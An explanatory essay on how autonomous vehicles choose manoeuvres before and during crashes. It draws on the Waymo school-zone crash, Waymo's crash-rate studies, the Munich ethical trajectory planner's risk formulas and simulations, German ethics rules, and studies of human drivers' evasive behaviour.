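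At 15 mph instead of 17, the Waymo would probably have stopped before hitting the pedestrian. Braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed, and 17² − 6² is 253, while 15² is 225, so the distance in which the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph was long enough to stop completely from 15 mph. This holds for any constant braking rate, provided that she appeared at the same distance ahead. The recorded speeds are approximate, so the result is not certain. A slower approach would also have given her more time to get clear, and she had already crossed most of the car's width when it hit her.

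The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The published facts don't establish whether the car was speeding moments before the crash, though Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that it probably was. A car leaving the zone at exactly 15 mph could have accelerated gently to 17 mph over the next 7 or 8 metres and still had room to slow to 6 mph before the point of impact.

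A car can obey the limit and still be going too fast for the conditions. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A driver passing a line of cars outside a school can expect a child to get out of one of them. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), police said the girl entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the guard, but children do this often enough that drivers are supposed to allow for it.

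Slowing from 17 to 10 mph for 100 metres would have delayed the car by about nine seconds, and it had no passengers. Drivers behind it might have had to wait, and a robotaxi that drove that slowly past every parked car in a city would be of little use. A developer therefore has to decide how much delay is acceptable to reduce the risk to someone who may never appear. That decision affects how risk is distributed, and the car acts on it before any emergency begins.

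The logs contain many examples of this choice, because people drive past schools every day. But a driver who passes at 25 mph usually gets through as safely as one who passes at 10, because no child runs out. Imitation learning would copy whatever speed was common. Reinforcement learning could favour a lower speed, but only if the simulation included enough children running out and the penalty for hitting one was large enough to outweigh the delay.

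The same choice mattered in San Francisco, where the Cruise car accelerated towards a woman who was still in the road. Pedestrian prediction contributed to both the car's speed and its failure to anticipate that the Nissan would hit her. Neither car faced a clear choice between hitting one person and hitting another. Both could have reduced the danger earlier by driving more slowly.

NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January to determine whether the car had been driving with appropriate caution near the school. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, their behaviour in and around school zones, and Waymo's response after the impact. The agency asked how many times each car had passed through a school zone and how Waymo determines the speed limit there, and it requested a brief explanation of the car's decisions. These answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply,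 so outsiders can't see how the software set the car's speed.

The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause by September 2026. It can recommend improvements, while NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. Neither agency has yet publicly answered the question about the approach speed.

### The British standard

The test in British law is broader than NIEON. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads in Great Britain safer. The law already applies a similar standard to people, whose driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver.

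A careful driver slows down outside a school before any child appears, as well as braking the instant one does. NIEON mainly tests what a driver does once a conflict has started, so a car could outperform it in Santa Monica and still have approached faster than a careful driver would.

The Act also leaves unclear whether a vehicle must be "at least as safe" overall or in each type of situation, the view Koopman took in the school bus case. Fewer crashes at junctions could compensate for poor driving near schools only if the standard applies to the overall record. The statement of safety principles will have to address this if the standard is to settle cases like Santa Monica.

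The standard is not yet fully in operation. In June 2025, the British government asked for evidence on what the safety principles should contain. It planned to allow small commercial pilots of driverless services from spring 2026 and to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's best answer to worries about missing training data is its record on the road. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, using data through January 2025. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury than the human benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

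The researchers took the human crash rates from police-reported crashes in the same areas and adjusted them for the places where Waymo drives most. They counted Waymo's crashes regardless of who was at fault, since leaving out those caused by others is a common way to make a company's record look better. They also compared crashes with similar outcomes, because Waymo has to report minor contacts that human drivers often don't.

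The work went through peer review, but its authors were Waymo employees. A study with the insurer Swiss Re provides a partial check, though some of its authors also worked for Waymo. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Against recent car models, many with modern safety equipment, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

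One criticism is that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a fleet could beat it without meeting the British standard. Suppose average drivers have 10 serious crashes over some distance and careful drivers have half as many. A fleet with 85% fewer than average would have 1.5, still well below the careful drivers' 5. Waymo's advantage is smaller when compared with careful drivers, but it probably remains.

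Deaths are harder to assess because they are so rare. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The 200 million miles that Waymo announced in 2026 fall short of that, and after every major software change it is uncertain how much the older miles still count.

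Even so, the record is strong evidence that a fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do, even if it hasn't learned from many real emergencies. Fast reactions and avoiding dangerous situations both help. But the figures count crashes and injuries and don't show what else the car could have done. A fleet could protect passengers over pedestrians in the few cases where someone had to be hurt and still have 92% fewer pedestrian injuries than human drivers.

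## A planner with the ethical principle written in: Munich, 2023

A planner that follows a written principle has to compare whom each possible manoeuvre would put at risk before the car brakes or steers. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) set out an early formula that, for each path the car could take, multiplies the severity of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Goodall considered the probabilities the most technically complex part and the severity the most morally difficult. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) proposed managing risk instead of debating trolley problems.

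Researchers at the Technical University of Munich built a planner of this kind that combines five ethical principles. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp described it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) and released the code. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in February 2023. Geisslinger's 2024 dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, adds a survey and more detailed tests.

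### From candidate paths to a risk for each person

The planner needs a list of the road users around the car, so it fits a modular system. Geisslinger chose that design because the decisions of end-to-end systems are hard to explain.

The planner first generates candidate paths for the next two seconds. Each one combines a sideways shift, such as one metre to the left, with a change of speed.

The planner then estimates where other road users will be, using a neural network called Wale-Net. The network takes in up to two seconds of a road user's past movement, the movements of others nearby and a picture of the road layout. For every tenth of a second ahead, it predicts the road user's most likely position, with a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. The collision probability p is the share of that probability that falls within the car's outline at that moment.

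Multiplying p by H, the estimated harm if the collision happens, gives the risk at that moment. The planner keeps the highest value along the path:

R = maximum over time of (p × H)

If a path gives a pedestrian risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 at three successive moments, her risk for the path is the highest of these, 0.3. Adding the three would count the same possible collision several times.

### Severity from crash records

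The harm estimate depends mainly on how abruptly a collision changes a person's speed. For road users A and B with masses m and speeds v, meeting at an angle α, the change for A is:

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

When a car of 1,500 kg travelling at 50 km/h hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg, her speed changes by almost 48 km/h and the car's by just over 2 km/h. A second formula turns this into harm between 0 and 1:

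H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The constant c_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. The model excludes property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender.

H is the probability of a serious injury, meaning one rated 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The researchers did not want to decide whether death is worse than lifelong disability, so H counts the two the same. But it also counts a death the same as a serious injury that heals.

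Even so, this is much more information than Waymo's experimental reward contained, which gave every collision the same penalty at any speed.

### Three manoeuvres

A pedestrian steps out from behind a tree on the right, too close for an approaching car to stop. The car has one occupant, and a cyclist is coming the other way in the left-hand lane. The car can brake in its lane, swerve left towards the cyclist or swerve right into the tree. Each entry in the table is an expected harm (p × H), and all the numbers are invented.

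| Manoeuvre | Occupant | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Swerve left | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Swerve right | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

A car that minimises total expected harm would brake, because braking gives the lowest sum, 0.30. A car that protects the worst-off person, meaning the one with the highest expected harm, would swerve left, because nobody's expected harm would then be above 0.16.

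In the Munich planner, the worst-off person is instead the one who could suffer the most severe injury, however unlikely that injury is. The highest severities are 0.5 for braking, 0.8 for swerving left and 0.4 for swerving right, so by this measure the car should swerve right and hit the tree. "Protect the worst-off" therefore leads to two different manoeuvres, depending on which formula an engineer uses for it.

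### The cost of a path

Geisslinger and colleagues argue that no single principle is enough. On its own, for example, an equality rule would prefer the certainty of the greatest possible harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them, because the first option treats both alike. They therefore combine four principles in a risk cost. For N road users, its terms are:

total risk: J_B = (R₁ + … + R_N) / N

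equality: J_E = average difference in risk over all pairs of road users

worst-off: J_M = (highest H)^γ

responsibility: J_R = r₁R₁ + … + r_N R_N

The dissertation combines them like this:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / N) J_R

The weights w determine how much each principle counts, and the planner prefers the path with the lowest cost. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks the worst-off term. Without it, that term would be much larger than the others in ordinary traffic because it leaves out the probabilities, which are usually tiny.

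The responsibility value r runs from 0 to just below 1 and reduces the weight of a person's risk in the total. The planner sets it by working out the area each road user can reach physically and legally. If someone would have to leave that area for a collision to happen, the planner treats them as responsible for avoiding the collision. It always assigns drivers of motor vehicles a little responsibility because their vehicles bring more danger into traffic.

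With weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off, γ at 1 and nobody responsible, the three manoeuvres compare as follows:

| Term | Brake in lane | Swerve left | Swerve right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk, J_B | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Equality, J_E | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Worst-off, J_M | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Weighted cost, J_risk | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

The car swerves into the tree. If the pedestrian had crossed against a red light and r were 0.5 for her, the cost of braking would fall from 0.252 to 0.226, below the 0.232 for the tree, and the car would brake with a 60% chance of hitting her. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that the responsibility principle is fair and deters people who might step in front of automated cars knowing the cars will stop. They acknowledge that a planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running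 for his life.

The formula in their 2022 paper was dangerous because it subtracted w_B J_R without dividing by N. With three road users and r at 0.5, the pedestrian's risk would count +1/3 in the total-risk term and −1/2 in the responsibility term, so the two terms together would favour paths that put her in more danger. The researchers had intended the shared weight w_B to prevent this. Geisslinger describes the danger in the dissertation and removes it by adding the division by N.

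The exponent γ also affects the manoeuvre, although it is only meant to bring the terms into a similar range. With the same weights and nobody responsible, the car swerves right if γ is 1, brakes if it is 5 and swerves left if it is 20. An engineer could therefore change the manoeuvre by adjusting a number that does not look like an ethical setting.

### A limit on acceptable risk

The fifth principle applies before the planner compares costs. The planner sorts the candidate paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid. It then chooses from the best level available. For valid paths, it adds costs for comfort and progress to the risk cost. If no path is valid, it uses only the risk cost.

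To check the limit for the car itself, the planner combines the risks from different road users:

combined risk = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × …

A car with a risk of 0.02 from one vehicle and 0.03 from another has a combined risk of about 0.049.

All three manoeuvres in the example would exceed any sensible risk limit, so a limit can't help the car choose between them. It is more useful before an emergency. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, the car came up behind a slow scooter with heavy traffic in the opposite lane. It overtook when it had no limit but stayed behind when the limit was one in ten million.

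But the planner calculates risks only for road users it has detected. It leaves out the pedestrian behind the tree until she steps out, so the limit does not make the car slow down beforehand. To make the car approach more slowly, as a careful driver would outside a school, a developer would have to add possible pedestrians to the calculation.

### What happened in 2,000 simulations

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection for comparing planners. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and other researchers had built others by hand to be dangerous. The first study compared an ethical planner that weighted the principles equally, a selfish one that minimised only its own vehicle's risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, those to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with the ethical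 planner than with the selfish one, while those to the planner's own vehicle were similar. But in the accidents that occurred, other road users suffered similar harm with both planners.

Geisslinger repeated the test with weights from the survey, the same ones as in the three-manoeuvre example, and also ran each principle alone. The table adds up the harm from all simulated accidents:

| Planner | Own vehicle | All other road users | Pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected people | Total |
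|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

(The unprotected people are also part of "all other road users".)

Most of the reduction in harm came from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner caused 46% less harm than the standard one. The ethical planner lowered the total by another 2%, but it cut harm to unprotected people by more than half. It shifted harm onto its own occupants, who suffered 0.51 more, and onto the remaining road users, mainly people in other vehicles, who suffered 1.07 more.

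The planner that protected only the worst-off did badly. Even unprotected people, whom it should have helped most, suffered more harm than under the selfish planner. Geisslinger explains the weakness with a two-person example, in which the planner accepts injuries that are certain to happen in order to avoid slightly worse ones that are only half as likely. A planner that minimised the highest expected harm might do better, but the study did not test one.

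The limit on acceptable risk made a larger difference than the choice between the selfish and the ethical planner. Adding a limit of one in 100,000 to the ethical planner reduced total harm by 21%, from 15.21 to 12.00. A stricter limit of one in a million reduced it only to 12.73. Geisslinger suggests that slowing down or stopping can cause more accidents in these simulations because the other road users follow fixed paths and do not react to the car.

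That limitation affects all the results and also prevented the researchers from testing the responsibility principle. The scenarios are much harder than normal traffic; the winning planners in a 2023 competition solved only 36% of them in one phase and 50% in another. Geisslinger gives no margins of error, and differences as small as 0.33 may depend on a few accidents. The simulation also seems to score accidents with the planner's own harm model, so an error in that model would go unnoticed.

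When TUM (2023) announced the planner, it had been tested only in simulation, and the university planned to try it on the road in its research vehicle EDGAR. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) supports the general pattern. It criticises planners that consider only their own vehicle's risk or assume that a collision is equally dangerous for everyone involved. A vehicle that balanced the risks of all road users did best at minimising overall traffic risk, though its own risk was slightly higher. The paper describes this as consistent with how people drive. If so, a written principle can match human driving in ordinary traffic, but this does not establish that the two match in the last second before a crash.

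### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights open. They want a social consensus among all road users to determine them, but suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals may choose different weights.

To show how a consensus might be turned into numbers, Geisslinger asked people nine questions. In each, participants chose, as outside observers, between two ways of distributing risk between two people. In one, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second safe. Option B gives the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of the maximum harm of 1.0. The total risk, probability times harm, is 0.48 in both options. Someone who cares most about equality should choose B, while someone who wants to avoid the worst injury should choose A.

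After removing people who had rushed through the questions, Geisslinger had 247 participants. On average, their answers gave 53.5% of the weight to total risk, 34.7% to the worst-off and 11.7% to equality. The three principles could account for all nine answers of 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% for random answers. The method therefore captures something real about how these people compare risks. But 80% of them were men, most were German, and people over 40 were underrepresented. Individual weights also varied so much that the average describes few participants well. (The Moral Machine, a much larger survey, asked people to choose between certain deaths.)

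Transferring the answers to a car raises another problem. The survey calculated the worst-off term with γ at 1. A planner with a different γ applies the same percentages to a different quantity, so it no longer makes the trade-offs the participants chose.

Letting owners choose the weights would cause different problems. The formula has no term that favours the car's occupants, which limits how selfish an owner could make it. But an owner could put all the weight on total risk without the pedestrian having any say. In the example, the car would then brake, with no risk to the owner, instead of hitting the tree as it does with the survey weights.

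Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who argue that the public has to decide whom self-driving cars should save. A public decision would include pedestrians, but voters would need to see what a weight does in actual situations, because hardly anyone has an opinion on whether w_M should be 0.35. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) offers another possible approach, which is to judge a vehicle's paths by how well they align with human reasons. Someone still has to decide what to do when a pedestrian's reasons conflict with a passenger's.

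### What the planner can know within a second

Even after society agrees on the weights, the car still has to estimate the probabilities. The Munich planner accounts only for uncertainty about how other people will move, not for errors in detecting them or controlling the car, so it probably underestimates the overall uncertainty.

Its bell-shaped forecasts also have a single peak, so they can average different reactions, as behaviour cloning does. If half the pedestrians in a given situation are still in place after one second and half have moved two metres, the best-fitting bell curve peaks at one metre, where none of them are. It makes that position about 1.6 times as likely as either actual position. A planner using this forecast could steer towards a person to avoid an empty spot.

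*Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) builds on the Munich planner and tries to make its forecasts more accurate. That should help in ordinary traffic, but even a better network still has to be trained on examples of people who freeze or run.

An error in the estimated severity can change the chosen manoeuvre, just as a wrong forecast can. With the full formula, raising the severity of hitting the tree from 0.40 to 0.45 changes the choice from swerving right to braking.

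Time also limits how much a good decision can achieve. In *Human injury-based safety decision of automated vehicles*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained a network on crash records to predict drivers' injuries and used it to choose between braking, accelerating and steering. They reconstructed 200 real crashes between cars and let the software take over at different times before impact. In the most advanced of their three application scenarios, it avoided 55.5% of the crashes when it took over with 0.5 seconds left. With 0.4 seconds left, it reduced injury severity by 64.1%, with 0.3 seconds by 29.0% and with 0.2 seconds by 9.1%.

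The software did better than emergency braking alone, which is good evidence that choosing how to crash can prevent injuries. In one crash, it steered so that the cars collided at the side instead of head-on. But the study did not include pedestrians or cyclists, so it does not show that anyone can predict their injuries equally well.

The software also assumed that the driver was alone in the car. In a crash on the passenger's side, it reduced the overlap between the cars to keep the impact away from the driver. If a child had been sitting in the front passenger seat, this could have directed more of the force towards her.

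Geisslinger found a similar problem in the American records. Crashes on the driver's side looked more harmful than crashes on the other side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. He corrected this by treating both sides alike. But the planner still has no data on how many people are in a vehicle, so a full minibus counts as one road user, the same as a car with only a driver.

Other gaps are harder to fix. If people who are unhurt in minor collisions seldom report them, the records make low-speed collisions look more dangerous than they are. American records may also be a poor guide to injuries in countries with smaller cars. Errors like these can lead a planner to put the wrong person at risk even when it follows its principle exactly.

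### The German rules

Germany has gone further than most countries in limiting such choices. In 2017, a government-appointed ethics commission published 20 rules for automated driving, and Geisslinger picks out four that matter for planning. Designers should prevent dilemmas from arising. The system must put people before animals and property, must not offset human lives against each other or sacrifice bystanders, and must not distinguish between people by characteristics such as age or gender.

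The commission treated true dilemmas, in which a car has to choose between one human life and another, as a separate problem. It concluded that these decisions depend on the particular situation, and that nobody can standardise them in advance or program them in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. But it accepted software designed with the general aim of reducing the number of injuries, and Geisslinger notes that it also accepted balancing risks against each other.

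The commission allowed vehicles to keep learning in operation only to the extent that this makes them safer and does not undermine the other rules. This does not clearly cover a policy that a developer trains beforehand and then leaves unchanged, but such a policy can break the other rules even if nobody programmed it to. If recorded drivers swerved more readily for children than for adults, a policy that copied them from camera images could learn to distinguish by age. The Munich planner avoids this by leaving age out of its harm formula.

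A German law of 2021 allows driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. They must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If danger to one person or another is unavoidable, the system may not use personal characteristics to weigh one against the other. According to Geisslinger, European Union legislation drew on similar German rules. The EU legislation contains the same ban and also forbids a vehicle to treat the lives of people outside it as less important than those of its occupants. The selfish planner would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

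These rules exclude some principles but do not determine which of the three manoeuvres is right. Swerving left exposes an uninvolved cyclist to a 20% chance of a collision. That could be a permissible balancing of risks or a step towards sacrificing a bystander, and the rules set no threshold between the two. The Munich formula has no term that protects people because they are uninvolved, so it would select a manoeuvre that was almost certain to hit the cyclist if the other terms outweighed that risk.

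The ban on personal characteristics can also conflict with accurate injury prediction. Wang and colleagues' model takes occupants' characteristics into account, and their crash files record age and gender. If the pedestrian in the example were 80 years old and the planner raised her severity from 0.5 to 0.7, the totals would be 0.42 for braking, 0.39 for swerving left and 0.36 for swerving right. To minimise the total, the car would then swerve right into the tree instead of braking. Her age would have changed the manoeuvre, although developers could argue that it only improves the estimate of harm and gives her life no extra weight.

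## What drivers do in the last seconds, and what a copy would inherit

Somebody has to choose the weights in the Munich planner. Copying drivers seems to avoid that choice, but the main obstacle so far has been that recordings contain so few emergencies. If a developer did collect enough of them, the vehicle would learn what drivers do just before a crash, which may or may not agree with a principle anyone would choose on reflection.

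### Goodall's three phases

In the 2014 paper that contains the early harm formula, Goodall also proposed teaching crash ethics by example. He compared the task to translation, where programs that learned from examples had done much better than programs built on experts' rules. Learning from examples helps when people can do something but can't state the rules for it, and he thought this was true of ethics. His plan had three phases, each to begin when the technology was ready.

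The first phase uses written rules alone. The vehicle minimises overall damage, following open standards that developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists have agreed on. Injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and protecting vulnerable road users takes priority. If two options would cause similar injuries, the vehicle uses a numerical safety measure to choose between them. If the rules conflict or do not cover the situation, it brakes and takes evasive action.

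In the second phase, developers train a neural network on simulations and on recordings of crashes and near misses. People, who don't face the time limit of a real crash, score the possible actions and their results as more or less ethical. The rules from the first phase still apply, and the network handles only the cases they leave open. In the third phase, the system also explains its decisions in ordinary language so engineers can find and correct bad reasoning.

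The second phase uses the same kind of recordings as imitation learning, but Goodall's scorers could give a low mark to a swerve that an imitation learner would be trained to copy as the right answer. Waymo's rated paths are similar, although its raters mark general driving faults.

Goodall warned that a carelessly designed system might learn how people behave instead of what they believe. His example is a driver who pushes a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to avoid a collision himself. He also worried that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers inside a neural network, where it would show up only in long-term crash trends.

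The plan treats what drivers did and what they should have done as separate questions. It still chooses a principle, which is to minimise overall damage, and it does not specify what to do when the scorers disagree.

### What the instrumented cars recorded

SHRP 2, the study of some 3,400 American drivers, is one of the best sources on what drivers do. According to the Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?*, it covers about 35 million vehicle miles. Hankey and colleagues sorted 1,541 of its crashes by severity: 637 were low-risk tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb, 633 were other minor contacts, and only 271 were serious enough that a driver would probably have had to report them to the police.

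Later releases added more events. *Data Dictionary for SynSHRP 2 Dataset* (2025) lists 1,340 crashes and 5,191 near misses from the study. In 43% of them, the recorded car hit or nearly hit the vehicle in front. Only 115 involved a pedestrian and 48 a cyclist, together 2.5% of the total. Most of those 163 events were probably near misses, so very few can show how a driver distributes harm between people outside the car.

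*Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study* (Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) looked at how drivers escaped near misses they had caused. In *Driving-Simulator-Based Test on the Effectiveness of Auditory Red-Light Running Vehicle Warning System*, drivers met a simulated car that ran a red light. *Human error in motorcycle crashes* (2021) covers real crashes, though riders have different options from car drivers.

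| Situation | What people did |
|---|---|
| At-fault near misses in SHRP 2 | 73% braked, 23% braked and steered, 4% did something else or nothing |
| Simulated car running a red light | 86% braked, 14% accelerated or did not react |
| Real motorcycle crashes | 47% braked, 13% swerved, 35% took no evasive action |

Braking is the most common response in all three, and *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) reports the same from other road and simulator studies. The share of drivers who do nothing varies much more, partly because an event counts as a near miss only if somebody evades. Seacrist and colleagues found the odds of an evasive manoeuvre to be 61 times higher in near misses than in crashes, but they caution that the search method alone may explain the difference.

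The search method also detects braking more readily than steering. Hankey and colleagues' most productive algorithm, which detected deceleration of at least 0.65 g (about 6.4 metres per second squared), correctly flagged near misses 3,950 times, compared with 56 for the abrupt-steering algorithm. One event could trigger several algorithms. The algorithms may have missed drivers who escaped by steering smoothly, so the true share of steering could be higher than 23%.

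Even a correctly recorded manoeuvre can be misleading. Goodall describes a "flying pass", in which a driver approaches a stopped queue at speed and then changes abruptly into an empty turning lane. In an earlier study of instrumented cars, the sensor data for this planned manoeuvre often looked the same as data from a near miss, so researchers had to check the driver's face for signs of alarm. A driving log with only positions and speeds does not allow that check.

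### When the reaction starts

Drivers also need time to respond. In a 1977 experiment on steering around an obstacle, reported in *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021), drivers took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds to respond with their eyes, another 0.3 to 0.4 seconds before the steering response, and 0.1 seconds to start the manoeuvre. In the total of 0.8 to 1 second, a car at 50 km/h covers 11 to 14 metres.

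Human drivers have no single reaction time. Like Waymo's NIEON benchmark, *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016) links the start of braking to how the visible danger builds up. Drivers also increase their braking faster in more urgent situations.

In the SHRP 2 rear-end near misses, the average time-to-collision when drivers started braking ranged from 3.0 seconds for those aged 70 and over to 4.2 seconds for those aged 20 to 24. In the few comparable crashes, the average was less than 2.7 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h reaches a pedestrian who steps out 8 metres ahead in under 0.6 seconds, so most of the recorded successes come from situations that left drivers more time than that.

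A policy that copies these recordings can also copy the driver's reaction delay. If a driver brakes 0.9 seconds after a pedestrian becomes visible, the recording shows the driver continuing to drive for those 0.9 seconds. A network that receives the recent history of the scene gets the lowest training error by waiting just as long, even though its computer could respond in a fraction of that time. Developers can correct this by moving the braking earlier in the training examples or by adding a penalty for collisions, but the network is then no longer trained only to copy the driver.

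*Interaction of oculomotor and manual behavior* cites several studies which found that drivers tend to brake even in some situations where steering might work better. Drivers who do steer tend to swerve in the direction the obstacle is moving. If a pedestrian is crossing from right to left, for example, they tend to swerve left, toward where she is heading. Two of the studies found that evasive steering was more likely when the time-to-collision was below 1.8 seconds or above 2.2 seconds than in between.

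These habits are only a rough guide to what drivers could do with more skill or warning. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) notes that most studies model the evasive manoeuvre itself, and few examine what human drivers are capable of in critical situations.

### One second to choose

Recordings can't show how drivers would choose if somebody had to be hit, so researchers have staged that choice. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) had 105 people drive a virtual car. A different obstacle blocked each of two lanes, and participants chose which one to hit by changing lanes with the arrow keys. The obstacles included objects, animals, adults, children and groups. In some trials one lane was empty.

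Fog hid the obstacles at first. Participants then had either four seconds or one second to choose. After leaving out four people, the researchers had 909 trials for each time limit. They gave each obstacle a value V and estimated the probability that someone would spare obstacle A and hit obstacle B. Leaving out small effects of the lane, the formula is:

probability of sparing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

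When people had four seconds to choose, the boy's value was 2.76 and the man's was 2.12, so the model predicts that people would spare the boy rather than the man 65.5% of the time. The model predicted about 92% of all choices correctly, but a simpler one, with one value for all individual humans and one for all animals, did almost exactly as well. The study is therefore good evidence that people spare humans before animals and animals before objects, but not that they distinguish between a boy and a man.

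With only one second, participants chose much less consistently. The model's accuracy fell to about 81%, and the range of values shrank by half. When one lane was empty, participants hit the only obstacle in 12.0% of trials, compared with 2.8% when they had four seconds. The researchers treat these as slips, since nobody had a reason to choose the obstacle. Participants steered into the more valuable obstacle about as often as they stayed in front of it, so late reactions don't explain all the slips.

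With four seconds, participants also slightly preferred to stay in their lane when the obstacles had similar values. With one second, this preference disappeared. Time pressure therefore affected lane preference as well as the number of mistakes, but Sütfeld and colleagues could not tell whether people's moral preferences had weakened or the mistakes had hidden them.

They conclude that an algorithm can be largely preferable to a human when time is short, but they still want it to follow human decisions from comparable situations. These views are compatible if developers use the decisions people make when they have enough time, which is close to Goodall's second phase.

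The experiment left out much of a real emergency. Participants couldn't brake or sacrifice themselves, and they knew that a choice was coming. Most were students or visitors to a philosophy conference. The researchers acknowledge that even the one-second limit was generous.

*How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual reality with text descriptions of traffic dilemmas and found only minor differences in people's choices, so the virtual setting may matter less than it seems. This supports using either method to study moral judgement, but it also suggests that the virtual experiment measured something closer to a survey answer than to a driver's reflex.

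### One hundred drivers and a tree

The example of the pedestrian, the cyclist and the tree best shows the difference between a common choice and a principled one. Suppose 100 drivers faced that emergency, and 75 braked in their lane, 20 swerved left towards the cyclist and 5 swerved right into the tree. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern in the studies, in which most people brake and those who steer tend to follow the pedestrian's movement.

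| Manoeuvre | Drivers | Total expected harm | Highest individual risk | Most severe possible injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 75 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Swerve left | 20 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Swerve right | 5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.4 |

A policy that copies the drivers' most common action would brake, and so would a car that minimises total expected harm. A car that minimises the highest individual risk would swerve left, as 20 drivers did, and one that avoids the most severe possible injury would hit the tree, as 5 did.

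The copy's choice matches the first principle here only because of the particular numbers. Suppose the pedestrian is slightly further into the lane, so that braking hits her 80% of the time instead of 60%, and nothing else changes. Braking now has a total expected harm of 0.40. Swerving left has the lowest total harm and the lowest individual risk, while avoiding the most severe injury still means hitting the tree. Drivers are unlikely to notice the difference within a second, so most would brake as before. The copy would brake too, and its choice would no longer match any principle in the table.

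A policy that reproduced the drivers' frequencies, instead of always taking the most common action, would brake in 75% of identical emergencies, swerve left in 20% and hit the tree in 5%, so whether it put the cyclist at risk would depend on a random draw.

### Did the drivers choose at all?

Applying a principle requires comparing people's risks first, and a driver who stamps on the brake in under a second may not have done so. Drivers tend to brake where steering would be better, and to steer the way the obstacle is moving. Both tendencies fit a reflex much better than a judgement about who should bear the risk.

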